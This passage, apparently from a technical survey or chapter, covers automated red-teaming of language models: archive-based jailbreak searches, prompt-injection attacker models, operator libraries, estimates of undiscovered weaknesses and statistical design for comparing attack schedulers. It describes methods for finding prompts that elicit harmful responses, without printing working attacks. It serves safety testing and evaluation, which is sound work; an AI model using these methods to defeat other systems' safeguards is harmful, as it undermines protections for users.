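An archive keeps the search broad by reserving a place for each kind of attack. The standard method, MAP-Elites, divides candidates into a grid of categories and keeps the best one found so far in each cell. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell, so a hundred excellent attacks of one kind can't push out a mediocre attack of another.

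*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this to prompts, using a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspelling. On each iteration, the program takes a random prompt from the archive and picks a cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly. A language model rewrites the prompt for the new category and then for the new style. Another model compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

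Picking a cell also sets the style the rewriting model must apply, so it is in effect picking an operator. The rule for picking cells is nearly the opposite of the schedulers' rules in the previous sections, because it gives more effort to the categories with the worst results.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the archived prompts worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and 98% worked on two less guarded models. These are percentages of the 100 prompts the archive kept, not of attempts, so they can't be compared with a bandit's success rates. The search did better than two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Attacks that work in one category evidently make good starting points for others.

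That reuse brings the repetition back, because the categories overlap and one effective prompt can fill many cells with small changes. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard a rewritten prompt if it shares too many word sequences with its parent. The filter removed about 24% of rewritten prompts. It made the archive much less repetitive, lowering Self-BLEU from 0.79 to 0.42, but the share of archived prompts that worked fell from 99% to 92%. The calls used to rewrite the discarded prompts were also wasted, though the program never had to send those prompts to the target.

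An archive also uses queries on cells that may contain no failures. A search with 4,000 queries can try 40 in each of 100 cells. In a cell where 10% of attempts succeed, 40 attempts will almost certainly find a failure, but where 1% succeed, the chance is only about one in three. A cell that is still empty at the end may mean that the target is safe there or just that the search was too short. A coarser grid of 25 cells would raise that chance to about 80% but would show less precisely where the failures are.

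### Quality-diversity searches in 2025 and 2026

*Quality-diversity* search looks for many good and different solutions. Recent work has combined archives with trained attackers and extended them to agents.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) objected in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that prompts with different words or embeddings may still use the same attack strategy. Their program, QDRT, searches a grid of 154 cells, each pairing a risk category with one of 11 attack styles. It trains four attacker models, each responsible for some of the styles. An attacker's reward is the product of the probabilities that the response is unsafe, that the response belongs to the assigned risk category, and that the prompt has the assigned style, so an unsafe response in the wrong cell earns almost no reward.

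On Llama-3.1-8B, QDRT filled 96% of the cells. GFlowNets, a training method that samples prompts in proportion to their reward instead of converging on the best ones, filled 74%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only success filled 58%. Rainbow Teaming filled 40%, but it started from weaker prompts than the trained attackers did. In this study, a cell counts as filled if it holds any prompt, even one that barely works. Wang and colleagues also report the sum of the unsafe scores over all cells. Dividing that sum by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.69 for QDRT, 0.70 for GFlowNets and 0.72 for reinforcement learning. QDRT therefore covered more cells with almost no loss in the average quality of the best attacks.

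QDRT had an advantage in this comparison because its training rewarded the same categories that the test counted. When a different model relabelled the attack styles, QDRT's total score fell from 102 to 96 and GFlowNets' fell from 80 to 72, so QDRT's lead does not depend on which of the two models labels the styles. It may still depend on the list of styles, which both models used.

*T-MAP* shows more directly how cells relate to failures. It uses a grid of 64 cells and tests agents by their actions. After each attempt, a language model analyses why the agent succeeded or failed, and the program records which transitions between tools tend to work. With 300 prompts per environment against GPT-5-mini, 57.8% of the cells ended with an attack that the agent fully carried out, compared with 32.5% for an archive search modelled on Rainbow Teaming.

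In a 64-cell grid, those shares correspond to about 37 and 21 successful attacks, which used 21.8 and 12.8 distinct tool sequences. Each archive held roughly five successful cells for every three distinct sequences. The weaker methods had far fewer successes but hardly any repeats. T-MAP found more kinds of failure than the other methods, but counting its successful cells would overstate that number by about 70%.

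The choice of grid can make coverage hard to interpret. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used a grid of 216 cells, defined by six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled 36 cells and stopped gaining after about 20 generations. Every prompt carried the same short placeholder request, so length may have had little room to vary. If each combination of strategy and encoding could produce only one length range, the search had filled all 36 cells it could reach. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, which looked for refusal phrases, gave every strategy the same middling score, so the scores couldn't be used to separate better attacks from worse ones.

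The most recent of these studies shows most clearly that a search can collapse to a few groups of prompts while still scoring well. After sorting the fixed set of prompts, Shelar and Desell used their four grouping methods to choose parents in live searches against Llama 3.1 8B, with ten runs of 2,000 evaluations per method. Both versions that linked neighbouring prompts reached a median score of 0.80 for their 50 best prompts, compared with 0.60 for a search without groups. One of these versions ended with a median of 55 groups, but the other, which judged similarity by implication, ended with a median of two and finished four of its ten runs with just one.

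The two versions differed in the topics they covered. Among the highest-scoring attacks, the version with many groups had 21 groups that traced back to 20 different starting topics. The collapsed version had 70 ungrouped prompts from seven topics, and almost half of them were variants of a single request about attacking databases. More groups did not guarantee better results. The version with the most groups, a median of 89, scored 0.69. Under every method, the top prompts became more alike during the search. The differences in score between the grouping rules were small enough to be due to chance. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, group structure, similarity and topic coverage together, which seems right because any one of them alone would have been a poor description of these runs.

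### When a narrow search is the right one

A team sometimes needs the search to concentrate on a few weaknesses. If users have already found a serious weakness, the developers need many examples of it quickly, first to understand it and then to train against it. Zymet and colleagues defend their aggressive bandit on these grounds, arguing that its narrowing may be desirable for users who want to focus on the main vulnerabilities.

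With operator A alone, collecting 50 examples takes about 500 calls, compared with about 5,000 if A were one of ten operators and the search chose among them at random. A narrow search also checks a repair faster. If the weakness were still open, 30 calls to A would all fail only about 4% of the time, so 30 failures in a row are good evidence that the repair worked against that attack.

A low success rate on attacks like those already found is not evidence that the target is safe. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,200 prompts from 12 of their archives, paired with safe refusals. On 300 prompts from three other archives, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

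The right reward depends on the purpose of the test. Before a release, the team wants to know how many ways the model can fail, so the reward for each new success in a cluster should shrink as the cluster fills, and the report should lead with the number of clusters. A minor weakness and a dangerous one each count as one cluster, so the team may want to weight clusters by severity. After an incident, the team needs to know the success rate within one cluster and how quickly it falls after the repair, and ordinary success rewards work well for this. A team that compares successive versions of a model needs the same mix of operators and behaviours each time, because an adaptive search could change the success rate just by shifting its calls among them.

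A team that wants both to reproduce a known weakness and to find new ones should run a separate search for each aim. With 4,000 queries, it might use 500 to reproduce the known weakness and then set the reward for that weakness's cluster to zero for the remaining 3,500. A single reward for both aims would lead the search back to the known weakness.

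## Extending the operator set when scheduling can find no more

A search can stay broad and still stop finding anything new. A schedule determines which prompts the search tries first, but only from those it can produce with its starting prompts, its operators and its rule for keeping results. If no sequence of operators leads from a starting prompt to one that exposes a given weakness, the search will miss that weakness under every scheduler, however long it runs.

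### What no schedule can change

This argument holds exactly for a fixed library of attacks. Suppose each of $N$ attacks produces one prompt per behaviour, and the target and the judge always respond to that prompt in the same way. After $N$ attempts, every scheduler has used the whole library in some order, so Success@$N$ is the same for all of them. With a library of 30 attacks, a good order can raise Success@1 and Success@5 but not Success@30.

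Chaining operators makes the set of possible prompts much larger. Ten operators form ten chains of one step, 100 of two steps and 1,000 of three, so 77 starting templates lead to 85,470 prompts within three steps. A budget of 4,000 queries covers less than 5% of them, and the schedule largely determines which 5%. The rule for keeping results can shrink the set of reachable prompts. GPTFuzzer discards templates that fail, so even with a better scheduler it couldn't reach a successful prompt two steps away if the prompt in between fails. A more lenient rule would fix this.

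Operators that involve chance weaken the argument further. A language model can in principle write almost any text, so when it serves as an operator, hardly any prompt is strictly out of reach. What matters then is whether the search is likely to get there within its budget. Suppose that, whatever prompts the search has collected, no operator has more than a probability $q$ of exposing a particular weakness on the next call. Under any schedule,

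$$P(\text{found within } n \text{ calls})\le nq.$$

If $q$ is one in 100,000, the chance of finding the weakness in 4,000 calls is at most 4%. A new operator that exposed it once in 100 calls would find it within 500 calls more than 99% of the time.

The bound is of little use when a search can build on partial progress. If a weakness takes three successive changes, each with a 10% chance of working, a search that keeps every partial success needs about 30 calls, while one that starts again after each failure needs far more. The schedule can matter a great deal in such cases, because each step needs the right operator.

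### Estimating what the search has yet to find

When discoveries slow down, a team needs to know how much its present operators have left to find. The Good-Turing estimate answers this from the number of clusters that the search has seen exactly once. If that number is $f_1$ after $n$ calls, the probability that the next call finds a new cluster is about

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

With 12 such clusters in 1,000 calls, the estimate is 1.2%, or about one new cluster every 83 calls. This works because if a randomly chosen call had come last, it would have found a new cluster only if no other call had found the same one, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 calls.

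The estimate is rough. If the search had also found six clusters exactly twice, the standard error would be about half a percentage point, and the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.2%. False positives inflate both the estimate and the count of clusters. If someone reads the 12 responses and finds that eight are harmless, the estimate falls to 0.4%.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to software fuzzing, borrowing it from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a sample has missed. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and its path through the program to the animal's species. Böhme ran AFL for a week on a library that decodes images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 447 paths that only one input had taken, which puts the chance of a new path at about seven in a million per input. After 24 hours and 124.8 million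 inputs, there were only 95 such paths, and the estimate had fallen almost tenfold. AFL's own display suggested the opposite, because the time it showed since the last new path was nearly 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second.

Estimating the total number of clusters is harder. Böhme used a formula called Chao1,

$$\hat S=S+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $S$ is the number found so far and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. For a red team with 40 clusters, 12 of them seen once and six seen twice, this gives 52. But as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage*, the ecological statistician Anne Chao proposed this kind of estimate as a lower bound, because a small unseen probability can contain any number of very rare species. A remaining 1.2% could be 12 clusters at 0.1% each or 1,200 at 0.001% each. In Böhme's example, the formula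 gives a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24, and AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. The first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low.

Böhme notes that such estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files and mutation operators. For a red team, an estimate near zero therefore means the current operators would find little more. The target may still have many weaknesses that other operators would expose.

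The method also assumes that every call comes from the same distribution, but an adaptive scheduler keeps changing that distribution. Suppose a scheduler gives 950 of 1,000 calls to an operator that always exposes the same weakness, and 50 to one that exposes a new weakness 2% of the time. The search will have seen about one weakness exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next call exposes a new one is 0.1%. That is right for the scheduler's next call, but choosing between the two operators at random would expose a new weakness in 1% of calls, and using only the second operator would do so in 2%.

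*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies this problem in fuzzers that learn from feedback. In such a fuzzer, the chance of finding a particular error rises during the run, and the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop the run orders of magnitude too early. In a small example from the image-library experiment, the forecast made ten minutes into the run was that AFL would cover 71.7% of program statements by 15 minutes, but it covered 83.3%.

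A red team can avoid most of this bias by setting aside a batch of calls in which it picks both the operators and the starting prompts at random. If 300 such calls produce no new clusters, the chance that another such call would find one is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

A curve can also look flat when the operators could still find more. Liyanage and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of time for week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. They found no sign of a ceiling for 31 of the programs, and for most of those, coverage rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in time. If a red team gained ten clusters with each tenfold increase in calls, it would find about three between 1,000 and 2,000 calls but only about one between 4,000 and 5,000. After 5,000 calls, the next ten clusters would take another 45,000, so the operators would be exhausted for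 practical purposes even though they could still find more.

### Evidence that the operator set matters

Researchers often choose operators by habit, and in optimisation the habitual choices are not always the best. *A review and ranking of operators in adaptive large neighborhood search* (Voigt, 2024) reviews 211 articles on vehicle routing and identifies 57 distinct operators for removing customers from routes and 42 for reinserting them. It ranks the 23 removal and 14 insertion operators for which there were enough published comparisons. The ranking combines head-to-head results from many studies, so it can include operators that have not all been compared directly.

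The ten most common removal operators accounted for 74% of the uses that Voigt could classify, but the two highest-ranked operators were not among them. Both remove customers who follow one another on a route, and the top one won 14 of its 15 comparisons. Most of the studies included neither operator in the set, so no scheduler could have chosen them. The ranking is uncertain at the top, since the two operators had only 15 and 21 comparisons, and researchers rarely report the operators they tried and dropped. Voigt also warns that most differences are small, because a search can usually find good solutions with one operator missing. Even so, the review advises against relying on adaptive selection alone, since performance may be poor if the initial set is wrong.

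Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted an attack to each defence, used far more computing power than the original tests had, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two prompt injection defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while a genetic algorithm with mutations suggested by a language model exceeded 95%. In a competition they held with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

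These results are strong evidence against judging a target by a fixed list of prompts, but weaker evidence for adding operators, because the new attacks also had feedback from the target and much larger budgets. For defences that only add instructions to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the defence. The old prompts may have failed against these defences because of their exact wording, in which case new variations from familiar operators would have been enough. The most direct comparison in prompt search is still from Goel and colleagues, who ran each version once and found that removing the five new operators reduced performance almost twice as much as choosing operators at random.

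### Adding operators by hand and retiring old ones

The simplest way to extend the set is to ask people for new attacks and turn the successful ones into operators. It is easy to neglect the second step and just add a successful prompt to the pool, which gives ten existing operators one more prompt to work on. If someone can describe what made the prompt work as a general instruction, that instruction becomes a new operator that can be applied to all 77 templates.

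The operators that people add depend on their time, skill and experience. Nasr and colleagues consider human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, but note that large-scale human testing is expensive and that people differ in ability. A team of similar specialists may keep proposing variations on the techniques they all know.

As the set grows, someone has to decide which operators to remove so that weak ones don't use up calls. In optimisation, Maturana and colleagues proposed automating this work through operator management, in which a program adds operators to an active set and retires them during the search. The program can still add only operators from the candidate pool.

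Retiring operators too quickly is a serious risk when successes are rare. An operator with a 2% success rate has about a 13% chance of failing 100 times in a row and about a 2% chance of failing 200 times in a row. Success rate is also a poor basis for deciding which operators to keep. Removing an operator that often succeeds loses little coverage if other operators reach the same clusters, while an operator that rarely succeeds may be the only way to find several weaknesses.

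### Libraries that grow on their own

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) describes a program that starts with an empty library of strategies and fills it from its own attempts. For each harmful request, an attacker model writes a series of prompts and a scorer model rates the target's responses. The program repeatedly draws two of these attempts at random. When one scores higher than the other, a summariser model describes the strategy behind the improvement, and the program adds that strategy to the library if it is new.

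Such a library can only contain strategies that have already occurred in the attacker's own attempts. A strategy that appears in one attempt in 1,000 can appear in every attempt once the library describes it, which can raise $q$ several hundredfold for some weaknesses. Noise in the scores is another limit. Two attempts that use the same strategy can score differently by chance, and a summariser asked to explain the difference will probably produce an explanation anyway.

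*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks for new attacks outside the search. Its program queries a database of academic papers for recent work on attacking language models and scores each paper for novelty, difference from the existing attack library and reported performance. A language model then writes code for the promising attacks and proposes others that combine ideas from several papers. The program tests each attack on part of HarmBench and revises those that succeed less than 30% of the time. It adds the attacks that pass to the library and uses a record of past results to guide their later use.

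On HarmBench, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of test cases for Llama-3.1-70B and 28% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 67% and 2% for *AutoDAN-Turbo*. The two tied on Mixtral-8x7B. Zhou and colleagues describe their program as better on all four models, but by their own figures it did worse on GPT-4o, with 69% compared with 76%. AutoRedTeamer needed only 82 queries before the test, while *AutoDAN-Turbo* needed 60,000. The programs also choose and combine attacks differently, so the comparison does not measure the value of the imported attacks alone.

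AutoRedTeamer can import only published attacks that work without access to the target's internals. Developers read the same papers and can train their models against the same attacks. The 30% threshold would also exclude an operator that succeeded 2% of the time but exposed a new weakness with each success, even though a search on a plateau needs such an operator. A better entry test would measure how many new clusters an operator adds per call.

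### Operators rewritten by a language model

A search program can also change its operators. *RefineEvo* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a search for programs that solve routing and packing problems. The search starts with five operators, each an instruction to a language model. A planner tracks how often each operator produces valid code and how often the result improves on its parent. When an operator keeps failing, the planner uses those failures to rewrite its general instruction as a more specific one. For tours of 1,000 cities, the full system's heuristics produced routes 1.4% shorter than those of the best competing program. That figure also includes the effect of storing lessons from earlier attempts.

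The rewriting model is limited to the failures it is given and the ideas it can already generate. In prompt search, it may also infer the wrong cause from a refusal, since refusals often give no reason. A rewritten operator needs a new record in the scheduler because its past failures came from a different instruction. If the program rewrites an operator every 50 calls, most selection rules will never have enough data to rank it.

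Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, had a language model rewrite seven parts of a routing search, including the operators, the selection rule and the rule for accepting results. The new versions beat a carefully tuned classic search under limits on both iterations and time. But the parts that did best on their own did not always form the best search together. A red team should therefore test a new operator alongside the existing ones, because an operator that does well on the original templates may add nothing to prompts that other operators have already changed.

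### Attackers trained end to end

An attacker trained end to end has no explicit operator set, because it learns to write and revise whole attacks. The largest example is GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections, using about as much compute as it spends on the corresponding stage of training for its production models. GPT-Red trains together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender and revise them.

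In scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human participants had. GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did better when it could query the defender. A smaller test on ten data-theft tasks is more informative about plateaus. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red attacked the same agent with the same tools, three times each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red continued. Anyone who had run only GPT-5.5 could have attributed the stall to the agent's defenses rather than to GPT-5.5's limits.

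GPT-Red trained on attacks that change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and had less training on long conversations, images and attempts to obtain forbidden content. Early versions trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders. The competition scenarios fixed the goal and where the attack could go, so they did not test the ability to think of a new kind of scenario. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

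OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in those scenarios fell below 4%. Yet Yin and colleagues' attacker, after practising on easier targets, succeeded in most of its test cases against GPT-5.6-Luna. The tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a low success rate for one strong attacker doesn't prove that the target is robust.

A smaller team can also train an attacker. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on some adversarial goals and tested it on others, using separate detectors to measure success on the new goals. The trained model did better than the untrained one on both sets of goals. A larger language model supplied the example requests, the methods of disguising them and the criteria for success. Training therefore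 rewarded the attacker for using this material well and gave no particular reward for going beyond it.

### Finding the cause of a plateau

A search may stop finding new clusters because the scheduler has underused useful operators, because the operators can produce few new clusters, or because the target has few weaknesses left. The checks below help separate these causes, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

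| Check | Scheduler too narrow | Operator set exhausted | Robust target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random operators and starting prompts | New clusters | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Operators held out of the search | Either result | New clusters | Nothing new |
| Human testers or a different attacker model | New clusters | New clusters | Nothing new |

Before trying any of these, the team should check that the program still works. The search also plateaus when the rewriting model starts refusing its instructions or the judge misses a new style of response. Briefly running the same search on a more compliant target will reveal most of these faults.

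For the held-out-operator test, the team sets aside two or three working operators of different kinds before the search begins, picking them at random so that they aren't just the weakest. It runs the search until new clusters become rare, then gives the held-out operators and the old operators the same fixed number of calls. Suppose the old set finds a new cluster in 0.2% of calls and a held-out operator does so in 2%. In 500 calls each, the old set would find about one new cluster and the held-out operator about ten. The old set would reach five by chance only about 0.4% of the time, and the held-out operator would do so about 97% of the time, so five new clusters is a reasonable threshold.

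If the held-out operator passes, the operator set was limiting the search. A failure is harder to interpret, because operators the team already had may resemble one another. Finding no successes in 500 calls would put the held-out operator's success rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence, but only for this operator and the prompts it worked on. Voigt recommends a related procedure for routing, starting from a small standard set, adding operators one at a time and keeping those that improve the results. Testing operators individually can miss pairs that work only together.

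A team can also use a pilot to roughly estimate how much another operator would add. Suppose each of $m$ operators gets the same number of calls, and $Q_1$ is the number of clusters that only one operator found. Leaving out an operator would have lost $Q_1/m$ clusters on average, so adding another of the same sort should gain roughly that many. If ten operators found 30 such clusters in total, an eleventh should add about three. If $Q_1$ is close to zero, more operators of the same sort will probably add little, and the team needs a different sort. For example, if all its operators rewrite a single message, it could try ones that spread a request over a conversation.

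The decision to extend the set depends partly on cost. At 11 cents per call and a 0.2% chance per call of finding a new cluster, the old operators cost about $55 per cluster. A new operator that costs $200 to write and check, plus $55 for 500 calls, has to find at least five new clusters in those calls to be cheaper per cluster.

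## Testing whether the scheduler helped

A fair test repeats the same search and changes only the rule that picks operators. Published comparisons often change something else too, usually the number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it accurately enough in both cases.

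One example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama-2-13B-Chat, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack drew 392 responses to each request and needed only one success, while the second drew a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two rates don't show which attack is better.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many responses each could draw. On 50 requests to Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites the prompt led a fictional-scenario attack by 32 points when it could draw up to 25 responses and the other drew one. When each could draw five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses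 may not explain the whole reversal.

### Fixing everything except the scheduler

The team first freezes the operator set (including the instructions and version of any model that rewrites prompts), the starting prompts, the judge, and the rules for keeping and abandoning templates. It then limits every arm of the experiment to the same total budget.

Starting prompts need more care than they usually get. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared the fuzzer AFL with AFLFast, a version that uses a different rule to choose which inputs to mutate. On one program, when both started from an empty file, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashing inputs and AFL found 448. When they started from a small valid file, the medians were 24 for AFLFast and 23 for AFL. A scheduler could likewise look excellent with one set of starting templates and useless with another, so the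 team should test at least two sets.

The budget should be set so that one arm of the test can outperform another. In AdversaBench, all 45 starting prompts eventually produced a failure, so the final success rate could not have shown a difference between two schedulers. Khandelwal recommends also reporting how many attempts each failure took. For a new test, a sensible budget is one at which choosing operators at random succeeds on about half the behaviours.

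The team also needs separate behaviours for tuning. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, for example, took its historical success rates from another benchmark. It also ran both of its learning schedulers on the same behaviour orders and reset them before each order.

### Which arms to run

Each comparison arm rules out a different explanation for a learned schedule's success.

| Comparison arm | What the learned schedule shows by beating it |
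|---|---|
| Random choice | Learning adds something to mixing operators |
| Fixed ranking or probabilities from past data | Learning during the search adds something to what the team already knew |
| Best single operator in hindsight | Switching between operators pays |
| Same schedule fed shuffled rewards | The gain comes from the information in the rewards |

In *AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026), AI agents write machine-learning code for Kaggle competitions. Five operators determine what each new agent does with earlier agents' work, such as refining it, merging two solutions or starting again from scratch. The program adjusts the operators' probabilities during the run, but the researchers never ran the second arm, with the initial probabilities held fixed. They acknowledge that "the marginal value of adaptive allocation is not isolated."

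The reported figures suggest that adapting the schedule may have helped only a little. Across all runs, the share of new solutions that beat the current one ranged from 17.8% for starting from scratch to 77.3% for merging. The average is 56.7% with equal weights, 64.7% when weighted by the initial probabilities, which the researchers set by hand, and 67.7% when weighted by how often the program used each operator. On this rough calculation, the hand-set probabilities account for eight points of the 11-point difference between equal choice and the adaptive schedule. But the win rates come from the adaptive runs and might have been different under another schedule, so only an experiment with fixed probabilities could settle the question.

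The best single operator in hindsight is a benchmark, since nobody knows in advance which operator it will be. A learned schedule that performs worse may still be useful, and the gap shows roughly how much performance was lost to exploration. The team should choose this operator on half of the runs and score it on the other half, because the winner of a small trial is usually ahead partly by luck.

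The shuffled-reward arm is a design suggestion, not established practice. After each call, the program gives the scheduler the reward from a randomly chosen earlier call. The scheduler still shifts its probabilities and favours one operator for a while, but its choices no longer reflect which operators work. If this arm does as well as the one with real rewards, the benefit came from varying the mixture of operators.

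Schloegel and colleagues ran an arm much like this one when they tried to reproduce the results of DARWIN, the fuzzer that evolves its operator probabilities. They replaced the evolved probabilities with random ones that changed at regular intervals, and found no statistically significant difference in code coverage. DARWIN's original comparisons with other fuzzers could not have shown whether evolving the probabilities made a difference.

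Shuffling works better with some selection rules than with others. Epsilon-greedy gives most of the calls to whichever operator leads, even when the rewards are meaningless, but under probability matching, meaningless rewards make the operators look alike and the shuffled arm drifts toward random choice. A team can avoid this drift by recording the probabilities from a real run, randomly reassigning them among the operators, and replaying them in a new run, which then concentrates its calls exactly as much as the original did.

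One more arm resends the starting prompts unchanged, to test whether the operators matter at all. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attacks had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

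### How many behaviours the test needs

If random choice breaks 60% of behaviours and a learned schedule breaks 66%, a test needs about 1,010 behaviours per arm, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. This assumes the arms are independent, as they would be if each had its own sample of behaviours.

Running both arms on the same behaviours usually needs far fewer. Some behaviours are easy and some are nearly impossible, whatever the scheduler. With separate samples, one arm may draw more of the easy ones by chance. With shared behaviours, only those that one arm breaks and the other doesn't help to decide which is better. If the learned schedule alone breaks a share $u$ of the behaviours and random choice alone breaks a share $v$, the number needed is

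$$N\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[u+v-(u-v)^2]}{(u-v)^2}.$$

| Broken only by the learned schedule | Broken only by random choice | Behaviours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 26.4% | 20.4% | about 1,010 |
| 15% | 9% | about 515 |
| 9% | 3% | about 250 |

The difference is 6 points in every row. The first row is what chance would produce if the two arms' results were unrelated. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied an equivalent formula to 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Pairing the two models' results on each question reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that multiplies the output of an ordinary sample-size calculator by one minus the correlation between the arms. With three of the five calculators and formulas tested, this gives about half the number needed.

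Many red-teaming benchmarks have about 100 behaviours. With separate samples of that size, a test can reliably detect a rise from 60% to about 78%. If both arms are tested on the same behaviours and disagree on a quarter of them, it can detect a difference of about 13 points. That is enough to detect a large improvement, but a real 6-point gain would reach significance less than a quarter of the time. If the results matched the second row, with 15 behaviours broken by one arm alone and 9 by the other, the p-value would be 0.31. A tie would not show that the schedulers are equally good, because the 95% interval would extend nearly 10 points each way.

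*GuidedBench* (2025) reports that 200 cases give more than 90% power to distinguish attacks whose success rates differ by over 10 points. That is too optimistic for yes-or-no results when success rates are in the middle of the range. With two independent samples of 200, the chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one is only about 56%.

Similar behaviours provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 100 behaviours fall into ten equal categories, and the difference between the arms has a correlation of 0.1 within a category, they provide about as much evidence as 53 independent behaviours ($100/[1+9\times0.1]$). When Kotawala allowed for subject categories in another benchmark, the number of pairs of neighbouring ranks that the benchmark could not reliably separate rose from four to six out of nine. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting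 standard errors that account for such clusters, along with the difference between each pair of models.

Comparing five arms with one another also gives ten chances to find a difference by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, corrects for all ten comparisons, including any a researcher might prefer not to report. Naming one main comparison in advance, usually between the learned schedule and random choice, requires fewer behaviours. If the learned schedule's comparisons with all four other arms matter equally, a simple correction raises the number of behaviours needed by about 42%.

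### How many runs each arm needs

All of these figures treat behaviours as independent trials, which they are not when one template can break dozens of them, as in TurboFuzzLLM. With one run per arm, even a thousand behaviours would only compare one search with another, and luck in either search could explain the difference.

Klees and colleagues found that comparing single runs can be misleading. On the program described above, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs in one run, and AFLFast found around 800 in another. Anyone comparing only those two runs would have picked AFL, although AFLFast's median over 30 runs was nearly three times AFL's.

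If the success rates of repeated runs have a standard deviation of $s$ points, detecting a difference of $\delta$ points takes about

$$R\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per arm, and slightly more when $R$ is small. With $s=8$, a 10-point difference takes about ten runs per arm and a 6-point difference takes 28. If $s$ was as high as 14 in TurboFuzzLLM, six or seven runs per arm would have given a good chance of confirming its 23-point gap between learned and random operator choice.

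Running each of the two arms 28 times would cost about $24,600, at 4,000 queries per run and 11 cents per query. Few teams could justify that for a possible 6-point gain. A team could test on an inexpensive open-weight model instead, but the result might not carry over to the real target.

The usual statistical tests also need a minimum number of runs. Schloegel and colleagues point out that with three runs per arm, the rank test most common in fuzzing research can never reach significance at the 5% level. Even if every run of one arm beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 0.10. They recommend at least ten runs, but 55% of the 150 papers they reviewed used fewer in at least one experiment, and 63% used no statistical test. Comparisons across matched behaviour orders similarly need a minimum number of orders. If a scheduler wins on all five orders, a two-sided sign test gives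 a p-value of 0.06, while six wins out of six give 0.03.

A team can begin with ten runs of random choice alone, which give a first estimate of $s$. These runs also allow a null test, which is a comparison with no true difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs such a test on two samples of the same model. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a sound analysis should find a significant difference in only about 5% of them. If it finds many more, its error bars are too small. This problem appears to be common. The same paper cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so a stated 95% interval would contain the true value only 57 to 76% of the time.

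### Reporting success, clusters and cost together

The main table should give each arm's success rate, number of failure clusters and total cost, with the spread across runs. To count clusters fairly, the team should pool the successes from all arms, hide which arm produced each one, and group them by a single rule.

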